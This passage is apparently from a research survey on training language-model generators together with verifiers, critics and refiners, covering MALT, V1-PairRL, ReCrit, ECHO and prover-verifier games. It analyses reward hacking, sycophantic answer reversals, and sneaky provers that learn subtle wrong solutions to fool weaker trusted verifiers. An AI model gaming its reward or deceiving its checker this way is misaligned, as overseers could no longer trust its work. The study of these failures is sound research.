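It is also unclear why they worked. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the reward model adapting as the generator changes, which closes off exploits. But the wrong solutions in the reward model's training pairs come from the assistant, not the generator. If the generator began submitting strings of brackets, those pairs would never include one labelled as wrong. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test also stayed within half a point of 89.7%.

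One possibility is that frequent updates keep changing the reward model's weaknesses, so no trick is rewarded long enough for the generator to learn it. Another is that the reward model learns to give low scores to anything unlike the generator's genuine solutions. Training the reward model on wrong solutions from other sources, including the generator's own accepted errors, would help distinguish these explanations. Using the generator's errors would require care, because Math-Verify's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. Of the 738 test solutions it rejected, 204 were correct.

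### V1-PairRL

In V1-PairRL, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters writes programs and also judges them. Its verdicts never enter the generator's reward, which is 1 if a program passes all its unit tests and 0 if it fails any. The model therefore cannot gain as a generator by persuading itself as a verifier, but both roles still update the same weights. Training maximizes a joint objective,

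*J* = *J*(generation) + λ *J*(verification),

with λ set to 1. For each problem the model writes four programs. It then reads programs in pairs and scores both, and the training code rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If *v* is a program's score and *y* is its test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the verifier earns 1 − |*v* − *y*| for that program when *v* is within 0.2 of *y*, and nothing otherwise. Its reward is the average for the two programs.

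#### Scoring everything in the middle

Without the 0.2 threshold, the verifier settled on its safe 0.5 for every program, which *V1* explains as a way to minimize the risk of being very wrong. The formula only partly supports this explanation. If a program has a probability *p* of passing, then without the threshold a score of *v* earns on average

*p v* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*).

A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, a score of 1 earns *p* on average and a score of 0 earns 1 − *p*, so a verifier that knows *p* can always do at least as well by choosing 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 does make sense for a verifier whose confident scores are right no more than half the time, which may be how the collapse began.

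With the threshold, a verifier gets no reward for a score of 0.5. Even a verifier that cannot distinguish working programs from broken ones can get an average reward of 0.5 by scoring each program 0 or 1, so hedging no longer gives it an advantage.

#### Writing programs that are easy to reject

The other possible collapse is that training on pairs of wrong programs could lead the model to write empty programs. An empty program fails its tests and earns the generator no reward, so the reward would not encourage a separate generator with its own weights to write one.

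However, the joint objective can favor submitting empty programs, because it adds the generator's and verifier's rewards. Suppose serious attempts at some hard problems pass 10% of the time and the verifier earns an average of 0.6 for judging them, for a total of 0.7. Empty programs never pass, but the verifier can earn 1 by scoring them all 0, which raises the total to 1.0.

The unit tests also do little to discourage empty programs on hard problems, because if all four programs fail, GRPO treats a serious attempt the same as an empty file. Meanwhile the verifier's reward keeps changing the shared weights, though it is less clear why those changes would lead to emptier programs. Standard policy-gradient training uses the verifier's reward to make the verdict more likely, not the programs under review. Any effect on the programs would have to come indirectly through the shared weights, and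 *V1* does not trace how this happens.

*V1* fixes this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. A generator that writes only empty programs produces no such pairs, so the verifier gets no reward for judging empty programs. But the verifier also never trains on pairs of two wrong programs, so it might learn to assume that one program in each pair is right. This does little harm in *V1*, which uses the verifier to pick the best of 16 programs. It would matter more in a judge that rewarded a generator for work on hard problems.

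*V1* describes these collapses but does not measure them. For the middle scores, one sentence in an appendix says that the model's solutions got much worse without the threshold in a version that scores programs individually. For the empty programs, *V1* gives no data and says only that the generator "may collapse". *Soft-SVeRL*, however, shows a curve of falling test scores for its always-yes collapse.

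#### Live and stale examples

With both repairs in place, V1-PairRL solved more problems on the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs. The gains were 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points on CodeContests. Both models produced eight outputs per problem during training, but four of V1-PairRL's were verdicts, so it wrote only half as many programs.

Judging in pairs also helped the model choose among its own programs. On the older version of LiveCodeBench, picking the best of 16 this way gave 53.9% accuracy, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to score programs one at a time. This does not make pairwise judging a safer source of reward, because in an experiment with adversarial critics, covered later, a pairwise judge was hacked faster during training.

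To test whether the verifier needs current examples, the developers trained another version on programs that the starting model had written before training. The version trained on current examples did better on all three benchmarks, although *V1* shows the differences only in a chart. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) similarly reports that freezing the verifier while the generator improved led to more verification errors and lower scores on five benchmarks. J-Zero's judge also did better with updates than without them.

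*Soft-SVeRL* gives some idea of how much the fresh examples add. It stabilized the self-grading model by training it on checklist verdicts with known labels and penalizing "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed the checklist. After 100 steps, the model scored 75.6% on IFEval, up from 73.9% at the start. Adding verdicts on the model's current answers, labelled by its own repeated votes, raised this to 76.3%, and taking eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%. Training with a separate, much larger verifier, which was kept fixed, gave 84.0% after 200 steps. Labelled and fresh examples prevented the collapse over this short run, but the model remained a weak judge.

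### What rewarding accuracy secures

A verifier rewarded for accuracy no longer gains by agreeing with the generator on an error, but only when its verdicts are checked against known answers. In Tango, only the final verdicts were checked this way, while the generator's reward depended on the verifier's verdicts on individual steps. Accurate verdicts also don't guarantee useful output. In the V1-PairRL collapse, the generator wrote worthless empty programs, and the verifier judged them accurately.

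The most direct test of whether the generator learned to fool the verifier would be to measure how often the trained verifier accepts the trained generator's wrong answers. None of the three reports gives this rate. Tango comes closest, reporting that its verifier's final verdicts on the training data kept improving on a combined accuracy measure, but that measure does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections.

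These results also provide little evidence about tasks without known answers, because the known answers protected training in several ways. They trained the verifier, directly rewarded the generator in Tango and V1-PairRL, and were shown to the reward model in Cooper. A Tango generator that wrote persuasive nonsense would have lost most of its reward even if the verifier had accepted it. A task with no answer key has none of these protections. A penalty for drifting from the starting model cannot replace them, because the limits that Moya and colleagues proved for training without outside information also apply to such penalties.

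A better test would be to train the verifier on problems with known answers, then let it set the generator's whole reward on problems whose answers the researchers had withheld. The generator would be rewarded for errors that the verifier missed, and the verifier would get no correction on them. The researchers could afterwards check the generator's work against the withheld answers. Tango's ProcessBench score suggests that some skill at finding mistakes carries over to other models' solutions, but those models had not trained against the verifier.

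## Teams of generator, verifier and refiner

When a third model, the refiner, rewrites the answer, the verifier's comments matter as well as its verdict. Accurate comments can help the refiner fix a wrong answer, but it can also make a correct answer wrong by following a mistaken comment. Credit assignment (dividing the team's reward among its members) also becomes harder, because all three models affect whether the final answer is right.

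### How MALT divides the credit

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trained three copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one for each role. For every training question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers for each critique. This produces a tree with 27 final answers, which a program compares with the known answer.

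Credit then passes backwards through the tree. A final answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A set of comments gets the average score of the three final answers that followed it, and a first answer gets the average score of the nine final answers below it. Anything that scores above 0.5 counts as a good example, and everything else counts as a bad one. In this invented tree, answer A is right, B contains a small mistake, and C follows the wrong plan.

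| First answer | Verifier's comments | Right final answers | Value of comments | Value of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | Approval | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| | Approval | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | |
| | Mistaken objection | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | |
| B (small slip) | Finds the slip | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| | Vague advice to check the work | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | |
| | Approval | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | |
| C (wrong plan) | Finds the error | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
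| | Approval | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | |
| | Approval | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | |

In the first stage of training, each model learns to imitate its good examples. The generator therefore learns from both A and B, although B is wrong. The verifier and refiner are then trained with DPO. The verifier's pairs contrast good and bad comments on the same first answer, so from B it learns to prefer pointing out the slip over approving the answer. The refiner's pairs contrast right and wrong final answers that followed the same comments. The generator skips this stage because DPO lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.25% to 51.25%. Motwani and colleagues suspect the score fell because Llama 3.1 had already had similar preference training.

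The values measure how useful a comment was to this refiner, not how accurate it was. The correct diagnosis of C counts as a bad example because the refiner could rarely act on it, while the vague advice on B counts as a good one. The mistaken objection to A would also have counted as good if the refiner had ignored it twice instead of once. *MarsRL* (2025), which trains a similar team, avoids that last problem by comparing each role's output with the reference answer.

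MALT's verifier learned to find real errors. In one problem, Billy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and shares 12 sodas equally among them. The generator counted four siblings instead of six and gave each three sodas. The untrained verifier repeated the division, approved the answer and added "Well done!" After training, the verifier counted six siblings and corrected the answer to two.

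The table compares accuracy on MATH, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). "Voting" means taking the most common answer from three runs.

| System | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.50% | 84.25% | 74.50% |
| One untrained model, voting | 52.50% | 86.75% | 75.75% |
| Untrained team, voting | 53.50% | 87.00% | 79.00% |
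| MALT, no voting | 52.25% | 83.50% | 77.50% |
| MALT, voting | 57.25% | 90.50% | 81.50% |
| MALT with an untrained verifier, voting | 54.50% | 85.75% | 76.75% |
| MALT without a verifier, voting | 54.75% | 84.75% | 76.25% |
| MALT's generator alone, voting | 54.00% | 84.75% | 78.75% |

Motwani and colleagues report relative gains of 7% to 16%, but those figures compare MALT with voting to a single model without voting. MALT with voting scored 2.5 to 3.75 points higher than an untrained team that also voted. Without voting, MALT did about as well as the untrained team. Replacing any one trained model with an untrained one lowered all three scores, though the tests used random subsets of the questions and the results varied by a few points from run to run.

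### What the generator can still get away with

MALT credits its generator only for the team's final answer, so the generator loses credit if it persuades the verifier to approve a wrong answer. In the tree, approving B led to three wrong final answers, which lowered B's value.

A weaker form of gaming remains, because the generator can leave work for the refiner. Training treats the wrong answer B the same as the right answer A, since both pass the 0.5 threshold. If the refiner could repair everything, every first answer would be worth 1 and training would not favor correct ones. The team's final answers would still be correct, so this would do little harm until someone used the generator alone or paired it with a weaker refiner.

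MALT shows no clear sign of this. With voting, its trained generator working alone scored higher than the untrained model on MATH and CommonsenseQA and two points lower on GSM8K, but all three differences were within the usual variation. However, MALT trains only once, on a fixed set of examples, which gives a generator little opportunity to drift.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) provide a better test in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator by reinforcement learning while a frozen verifier commented on its work. The generator wrote an answer, read the comments and revised, and only the last version had to match the known answer. Its first attempts still improved, although it could have neglected them and relied on the comments. Their accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on one group of hard mathematics problems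 and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a harder group. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, without the verifier, produced no gain.

This result may not carry over to MALT. Wu and Raghunathan use the same model to generate and refine, so what it learns from revising can also improve its first attempts. MALT's generator and refiner have separate weights, so nothing the refiner learns reaches the generator.

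### Refiners that abandon correct answers

A refiner can satisfy the verifier by abandoning a correct answer that the verifier rejects. MALT's reward discourages this. In one of its training examples, Marco has 500 trading cards, a quarter of them duplicates, and swaps a fifth of the duplicates for new cards. The first answer, 25 new cards, was correct. One refinement changed it to 125, and DPO trained the refiner to prefer a version that kept 25.

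Models often acquire this habit in earlier training. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered chemistry questions and was then told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. When told that its answer was correct, it abandoned 2% to 3% of its correct answers. The damage was greatest after preference optimization, when telling the model it was wrong left its accuracy 9.2 points lower than neutrally asking it to review its answer. Because the questions and first answers were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence of sycophancy and not just of unreliable revision.

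The wording of an objection may matter more than its content. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a small test with 20 correct answers per model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 kept all of them when a critique questioned their reasoning without saying the model had been wrong. Adding that statement caused reversals. Even "Are you sure?" led GPT-5.2 to abandon 20% of its correct answers. A verifier that gives its verdict before its explanation could therefore lead a refiner to abandon correct answers it would have kept if given only the explanation.

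Some refiners are less easily misled. In *CriticGen* (2026), revision made 27% of answers worse with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but only about 4% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training a smaller Qwen model to turn its evaluations into revisions reduced the share of answers it made worse from 11% to 7%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also found that an explicit self-critique step helped in most settings, with limited changes from right to wrong.

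#### ReCrit's four rewards

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, set out to train this habit away. A Qwen3.5 model answers a science question, receives a stock remark and answers again. The remark may challenge the answer, ask for a check or express support, but it contains no information about the question. Mixing the three tones stops the model from learning that a remark always means "change your answer". The reward depends on whether the first and second answers are correct:

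| First answer → second answer | Xu and colleagues' name | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right → right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Right → wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |

Their "sycophancy" is broader than the sense used here, since a model may also lose a right answer after a neutral or supportive remark.

Under ReCrit's weights, keeping a right answer instead of losing it raises the reward by 1.6, while fixing a wrong answer instead of leaving it wrong raises it by 1.1. A reward for the final answer alone would make the two increases equal. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to try again. When Xu and colleagues raised that penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones.

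The weights also create an incentive to get the first answer wrong, because fixing a mistake earns more than being right both times. Xu and colleagues limit this incentive by applying the reward mainly to the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on all three benchmarks for the four-billion-parameter model but held steady or rose for the nine-billion-parameter one, so there is little sign that the models exploited the incentive.

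The next table shows the larger model's results as the researchers added each part of the method. The figures are averages over three science benchmarks, and the middle columns are shares of all questions.

| Version | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| + reward for the final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| + separate rewards for the four cases | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
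| + the weights above | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| + more weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| + a model that settles the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased changes from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong about equally, so accuracy barely moved. With the four-part reward, the two no longer rose together. By the fifth row, the model was changing 3.6% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.9% before training.

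The last addition undid this improvement. It is a second, separately trained model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. Xu and colleagues describe it as a way to put the answer into a consistent form, but it evidently changed many answers, and full ReCrit lost 9.8% of the correct ones. On all three benchmarks and with both model sizes, full ReCrit lost more correct answers than the untrained model did. It still scored higher overall because it corrected many more wrong ones.

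ReCrit also does not show how the model would respond to a verifier that gives reasons. A detailed but mistaken objection would presumably be harder to resist than a stock remark, which contains no argument.

Penalizing revisions that make the work worse can also teach an agent to reflect less often. *ReLook* (2025) reports this effect in an agent trained to write web pages with a critic's help. *ReLook* replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. This protects good work from a mistaken critic if the score is reliable.

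### Paying a critic for looks or for results

MALT judges comments by the final answers they lead to. For essays and research reports, there are no known answers to supply that signal, and the final quality may have little to do with the comments. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three ways of rewarding a critic on such tasks. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote a text and revised it, a second copy served as the critic, and a frozen model, gpt-oss-120b, calculated the critic's reward:

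- The quality reward rated the critique alone, for example on whether it was specific and easy to act on.
- The improvement reward compared the text before and after revision, without looking at the critique.
- The combined reward, TAIScore, considered whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

For every text, the critic wrote four critiques and the same writer revised the text once for each critique, so that GRPO could compare the results. The table gives scores on WritingBench, where the untrained model scored 72.33. The middle column shows how much a single revision improved the text. The last column shows the writer's score after DPO trained the writer to prefer successful revisions to its first drafts.

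| Feedback | Gain from one revision | Score after training the writer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | – |
| The same generic critique for every text | +1.01 | – |
| A TAIScore critique of a different text | +0.55 | – |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic trained on quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic trained on improvement | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic trained on TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

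The first two rows show why rewarding a critic for improvement is a concern. A writer that tries again without a critique gains about a point, so a critic could earn reward for an empty critique. Kim and colleagues argue that this can happen but do not measure how often it does. Their results suggest that the problem wasn't severe, since the critic trained on improvement helped twice as much as a generic critique. GRPO probably helped, because all four critiques in a group apply to the same text and the same writer. The gain from trying again is therefore roughly equal across the group and gives an empty critique no advantage.

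Rewarding critics for the quality of their critiques has a different problem, because a critique can be rated highly and still be too hard to act on. A 32-billion-parameter critic's advice on a martial-arts story scored 9.00 out of 10 for quality, while an eight-billion-parameter critic's scored 8.33. The larger critic had asked for a coordinated redesign of the plot, symbolism and dialogue, and the writer carried out only parts of it. A judge gave the writer 3.50 for following that advice, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's simpler requests. A critic rewarded partly for being followed might request only easy changes, which is why TAIScore also measures whether the weakness the critic identifies matters.

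None of this training used known answers, so both models could have learned to exploit the frozen judge. A comparison by human readers offers some reassurance. Three annotators compared texts for 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the writer trained with the TAIScore critic 35 times and the writer trained with the much larger untrained critic 7 times, with 7 ties.

Rewarding a critic for resembling human critics produced clearer gaming. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on how many of a human reviewer's points its critiques covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques. A reward that also penalized irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The developers then set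 the similarity checker to test for repetition first.

### Critics that train alongside the generator

Kim and colleagues also alternated between training the critic and training the writer for three rounds. This raised the WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72, with the same total number of training examples, and human readers preferred the result 36 times to 5. The updated critic may not account for all of the improvement, since each round also gave the writer examples based on its own latest drafts.

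Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, updated both models at every step in ECHO, a system for agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run simulated science experiments and search for information. The agent attempts a task and receives a score *s*₀ from the environment. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again after each one. If a new attempt scores *s*₁, the critic earns

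ln[(1.1 − *s*₀) ÷ (1.1 − *s*₁)].

This rewards progress more heavily near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.05. The critic therefore has an incentive to look for small remaining faults in good work, and it loses reward if the new attempt is worse.

With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, ECHO averaged 77.9 across the four environments, compared with 70.6 for ordinary GRPO, which has no critic. With a frozen critic, the average was 69.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to staleness, because the agent's mistakes change during training and old advice stops being relevant. But the frozen critic appears to have been the untrained starting model, so the experiment shows that training the critic helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from continuing to update it. Comparing ECHO with a critic that was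 trained for a while and then frozen would measure the benefit of continued updates.

These critiques became more specific as training rewarded improvement. On the shopping site, a separate model classed 62% of them as coarse early in training and 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. In the late phase, retrying with a critique raised the agent's score by 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points without one.

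ECHO's agent and critic depend on the same external score, and Li and colleagues warn that both could learn to exploit its errors. They suspect that some of the fast early progress on the search task came from the critic correcting the output format, to which the grader was very sensitive. Correcting the format is legitimate if users need it, but it shows how a critic's feedback can come to focus on satisfying the grader.

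### Why correct verdicts are not enough

RL Tango used known answers to reward the verifier for correct final verdicts, not for correct step-by-step judgements, but those judgements improved too. Wu and Raghunathan found less benefit from the same kind of reward when a generator had to use the verifier's comments. Their generator revised its work for up to 20 rounds on mathematics problems that it usually failed. With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stalled while the verifier's scores kept rising, much as GPT-3.5's essay scores had. Rewarding the verifier for correct verdicts helped only slightly, and adding a reward for comments that GPT-5.2 rated highly also had little effect.

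A verifier can reach a correct verdict without locating the mistake. Wu and Raghunathan therefore gave a copy of the verifier the reference solution, which made mistakes easier to find. They trained the ordinary verifier to reproduce that copy's comments without seeing the reference solution, and kept the reward for correct verdicts. On problems that the generator had solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with this verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

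To measure the effect of the verifier's comments separately from its verdicts, they replaced every verdict with the correct one. In the baseline, the generator was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Adding the untrained verifier's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points on the same problems, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2. In a related approach, *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages, first to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and then to improve the revised answer. In one of its examples, poor advice led to another wrong answer, while the critic trained in both stages identified the error and suggested a change that fixed it.

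## Adversarial training with an outside check on the truth

Most of the verifiers and critics described so far learned from mistakes that a generator happened to make. Adversarial training adds a model that earns reward for producing mistakes a verifier misses, or for finding faults in a generator's output. It also needs an outside check on whether a mistake is real, because otherwise the models could earn reward through persuasion or false accusations.

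### The prover–verifier game

Anil and colleagues took the idea from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science. A powerful but untrusted model, called the prover, plays the part of the generator and sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker but trusted verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

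A good verifier in this game is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no. It needs both properties, because a verifier that approves everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

Whether the game produces such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes" and the prover commits first. The verifier can then adapt to any pattern in the prover's messages. The prover's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages carry no information, the verifier's best strategy is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. If the messages are informative enough for the verifier to give "yes" 0.9 when it is correct and 0.1 when it is not,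 the prover's average loss rises to about 1.20. The prover therefore does best with messages that reveal nothing, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

The incentives improve if the verifier commits first. The prover will find any false proof that the verifier's rule accepts, so the verifier does best with a rule that accepts none, such as "look at the coordinates and say yes only if a plus sign is there". When there is a plus sign, the prover's best response to that rule is to send the right coordinates. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy knowing that the follower will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier leads and sees the question only after committing, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. (A verifier that saw the question first could commit to the right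 answer and ignore the prover.) If both sides commit at once, a complete and sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

The proof assumes that the verifier has a complete and sound rule available, which may be false when a small model judges hard mathematics.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used grade-school mathematics and models from the GPT-4 family, so their numbers are now dated. The verifier judged whether a worked solution was correct. Depending on its prompt, one large prover was supposed to write either correct solutions that the verifier would accept (the "helpful" role) or wrong solutions that it would accept (the "sneaky" role). In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained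 with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

Each round began by training the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so that it learned to give the right one a higher score. A program labelled the solutions by comparing their final answers with known ones. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, on a separate half of the problems. Both models went back to their original weights at the start of the next round. Only the training data changed, as wrong solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers were added to the labelled set. The verifier therefore learned from how earlier provers had responded, whereas the leader in the theory works out in advance how a prover will respond.

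The prover's reward depended on the verifier's score, measured relative to the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role:

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, score above average | + score | − score |
| Sneaky role, score above average | − score | + score |
| Either role, score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

Even the helpful role leaves some room for gaming. The prover loses 0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores below average. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put persuasiveness first because a stricter reward had worked worse. The stricter reward gave the prover the verifier's score only if the solution's correctness matched the role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The two roles then drifted into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart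 throughout training. A verifier could therefore do well by recognizing the style, without checking the mathematics. Under the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance in the last one.

### What changed over the rounds

The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The two roles shared weights, which might have slowed the sneaky prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. A verifier one hundredth of the prover's size withstood all of them for 8,000 steps after the first round of training. With a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues describe these attacks as far from complete, and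 a longer attack might have succeeded.

Training worked less well when the gap in size was wider or absent. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. If they are right, teams whose members are copies of one model may be more vulnerable to this kind of gaming.

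The surviving errors became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that five times nine is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. All the arithmetic in the round 3 solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

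The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds only about half as much as that of a prover trained on correctness alone, but its solutions stayed readable. Kirchner and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 paid reviewers, who had at most 45 seconds per solution. The reviewers made almost twice as many errors on solutions from the correctness-only prover as on less optimized ones. That prover had started to solve each problem several ways at once, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. With the helpful prover, the reviewers became faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they did as well as they had on solutions from before training.

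The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten reviewers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

### Paying for persuasion alone

In another version of the experiment, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only by the verifier's score, with no check against known answers. The verifier still trained on labelled solutions to its half of the problems. This comes close to the test missing from the RL Tango, Cooper and V1-PairRL experiments.

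Kirchner and colleagues let each round run until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then added its right and wrong solutions to the verifier's training data. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, though there were some setbacks with one size of verifier. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before they could withstand 8,000 steps. Retraining on the prover's own errors, which Cooper did not try, therefore made the verifier harder to game.

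But the protection was incomplete. The verifiers only sometimes became more resistant to the other kinds of attack, and in the pilot the reviewers did not get noticeably better at judging this prover's solutions. At the end of each round, the prover also lost everything it had learned, whereas a generator that kept its weights might carry tricks from one verifier to the next.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) put earlier versions of the game into a common framework and proposed new ones, which they tested on a toy graph problem and on checking computer code. Others have tried to recover the accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover lost.

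### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. They suggest avoiding it by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get the right answer and is then frozen. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check.

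The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. The verifier trains on labelled work from both roles.

Kim and Lee prove a version of the earlier theorem for this game. If the verifier leads, the three players are in equilibrium exactly when

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer,
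- the verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct, and
- the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer.

The proof works much like the previous one. If the verifier gave any credit to a wrong solution, the sneaky translator could get more reward by writing that solution, and the verifier would be penalized for the mistake. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could get more reward by changing it back. Completeness no longer requires the answer to be right every time, which suits a solver that sometimes fails. But the proof still relies on having a perfect verifier.

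When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to write up the wrong answer. In the theory, it gets a higher reward for a more convincing write-up. Kim and Lee changed this in training, where an above-average score for a wrong answer lowers the translator's reward. A below-average score lowers it even more, so the translator gets the most reward for a wrong answer when its write-up is only slightly more convincing than average.

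They tested the method on grade-school mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy loss almost vanished. This result is less impressive than it looks because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to finish with it. The 22.3% figure may also overstate the benefit of the split. Kim and Lee point out that the prover in the ordinary game could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

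It is less clear that the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter is not always better. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. The faithful translator's final version gives 42 for yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Because the written steps are the same, a verifier can tell which answer is right only by adding the two numbers itself.

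### A critic that names one fault

A single label for a whole answer works for a word problem, but a short biography can contain 30 separate claims and a program can receive endless inputs. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a critic name one likely fault in the generator's answer, such as a false claim or an input that would break the program. An external validator checks only that fault. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

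The method rests on a simple observation. An answer passes every possible check exactly when it passes the one it is most likely to fail. If *R*(*a*, *c*) is 1 when answer *a* passes check *c* and 0 when it fails, then training looks for

max over generators of [min over critics of the average *R*(*a*, *c*)].

A generator could beat a perfect critic every time only by writing faultless answers. A real critic misses some faults, which then go unpenalized, so the generator's reward tends to overstate the quality of its work.

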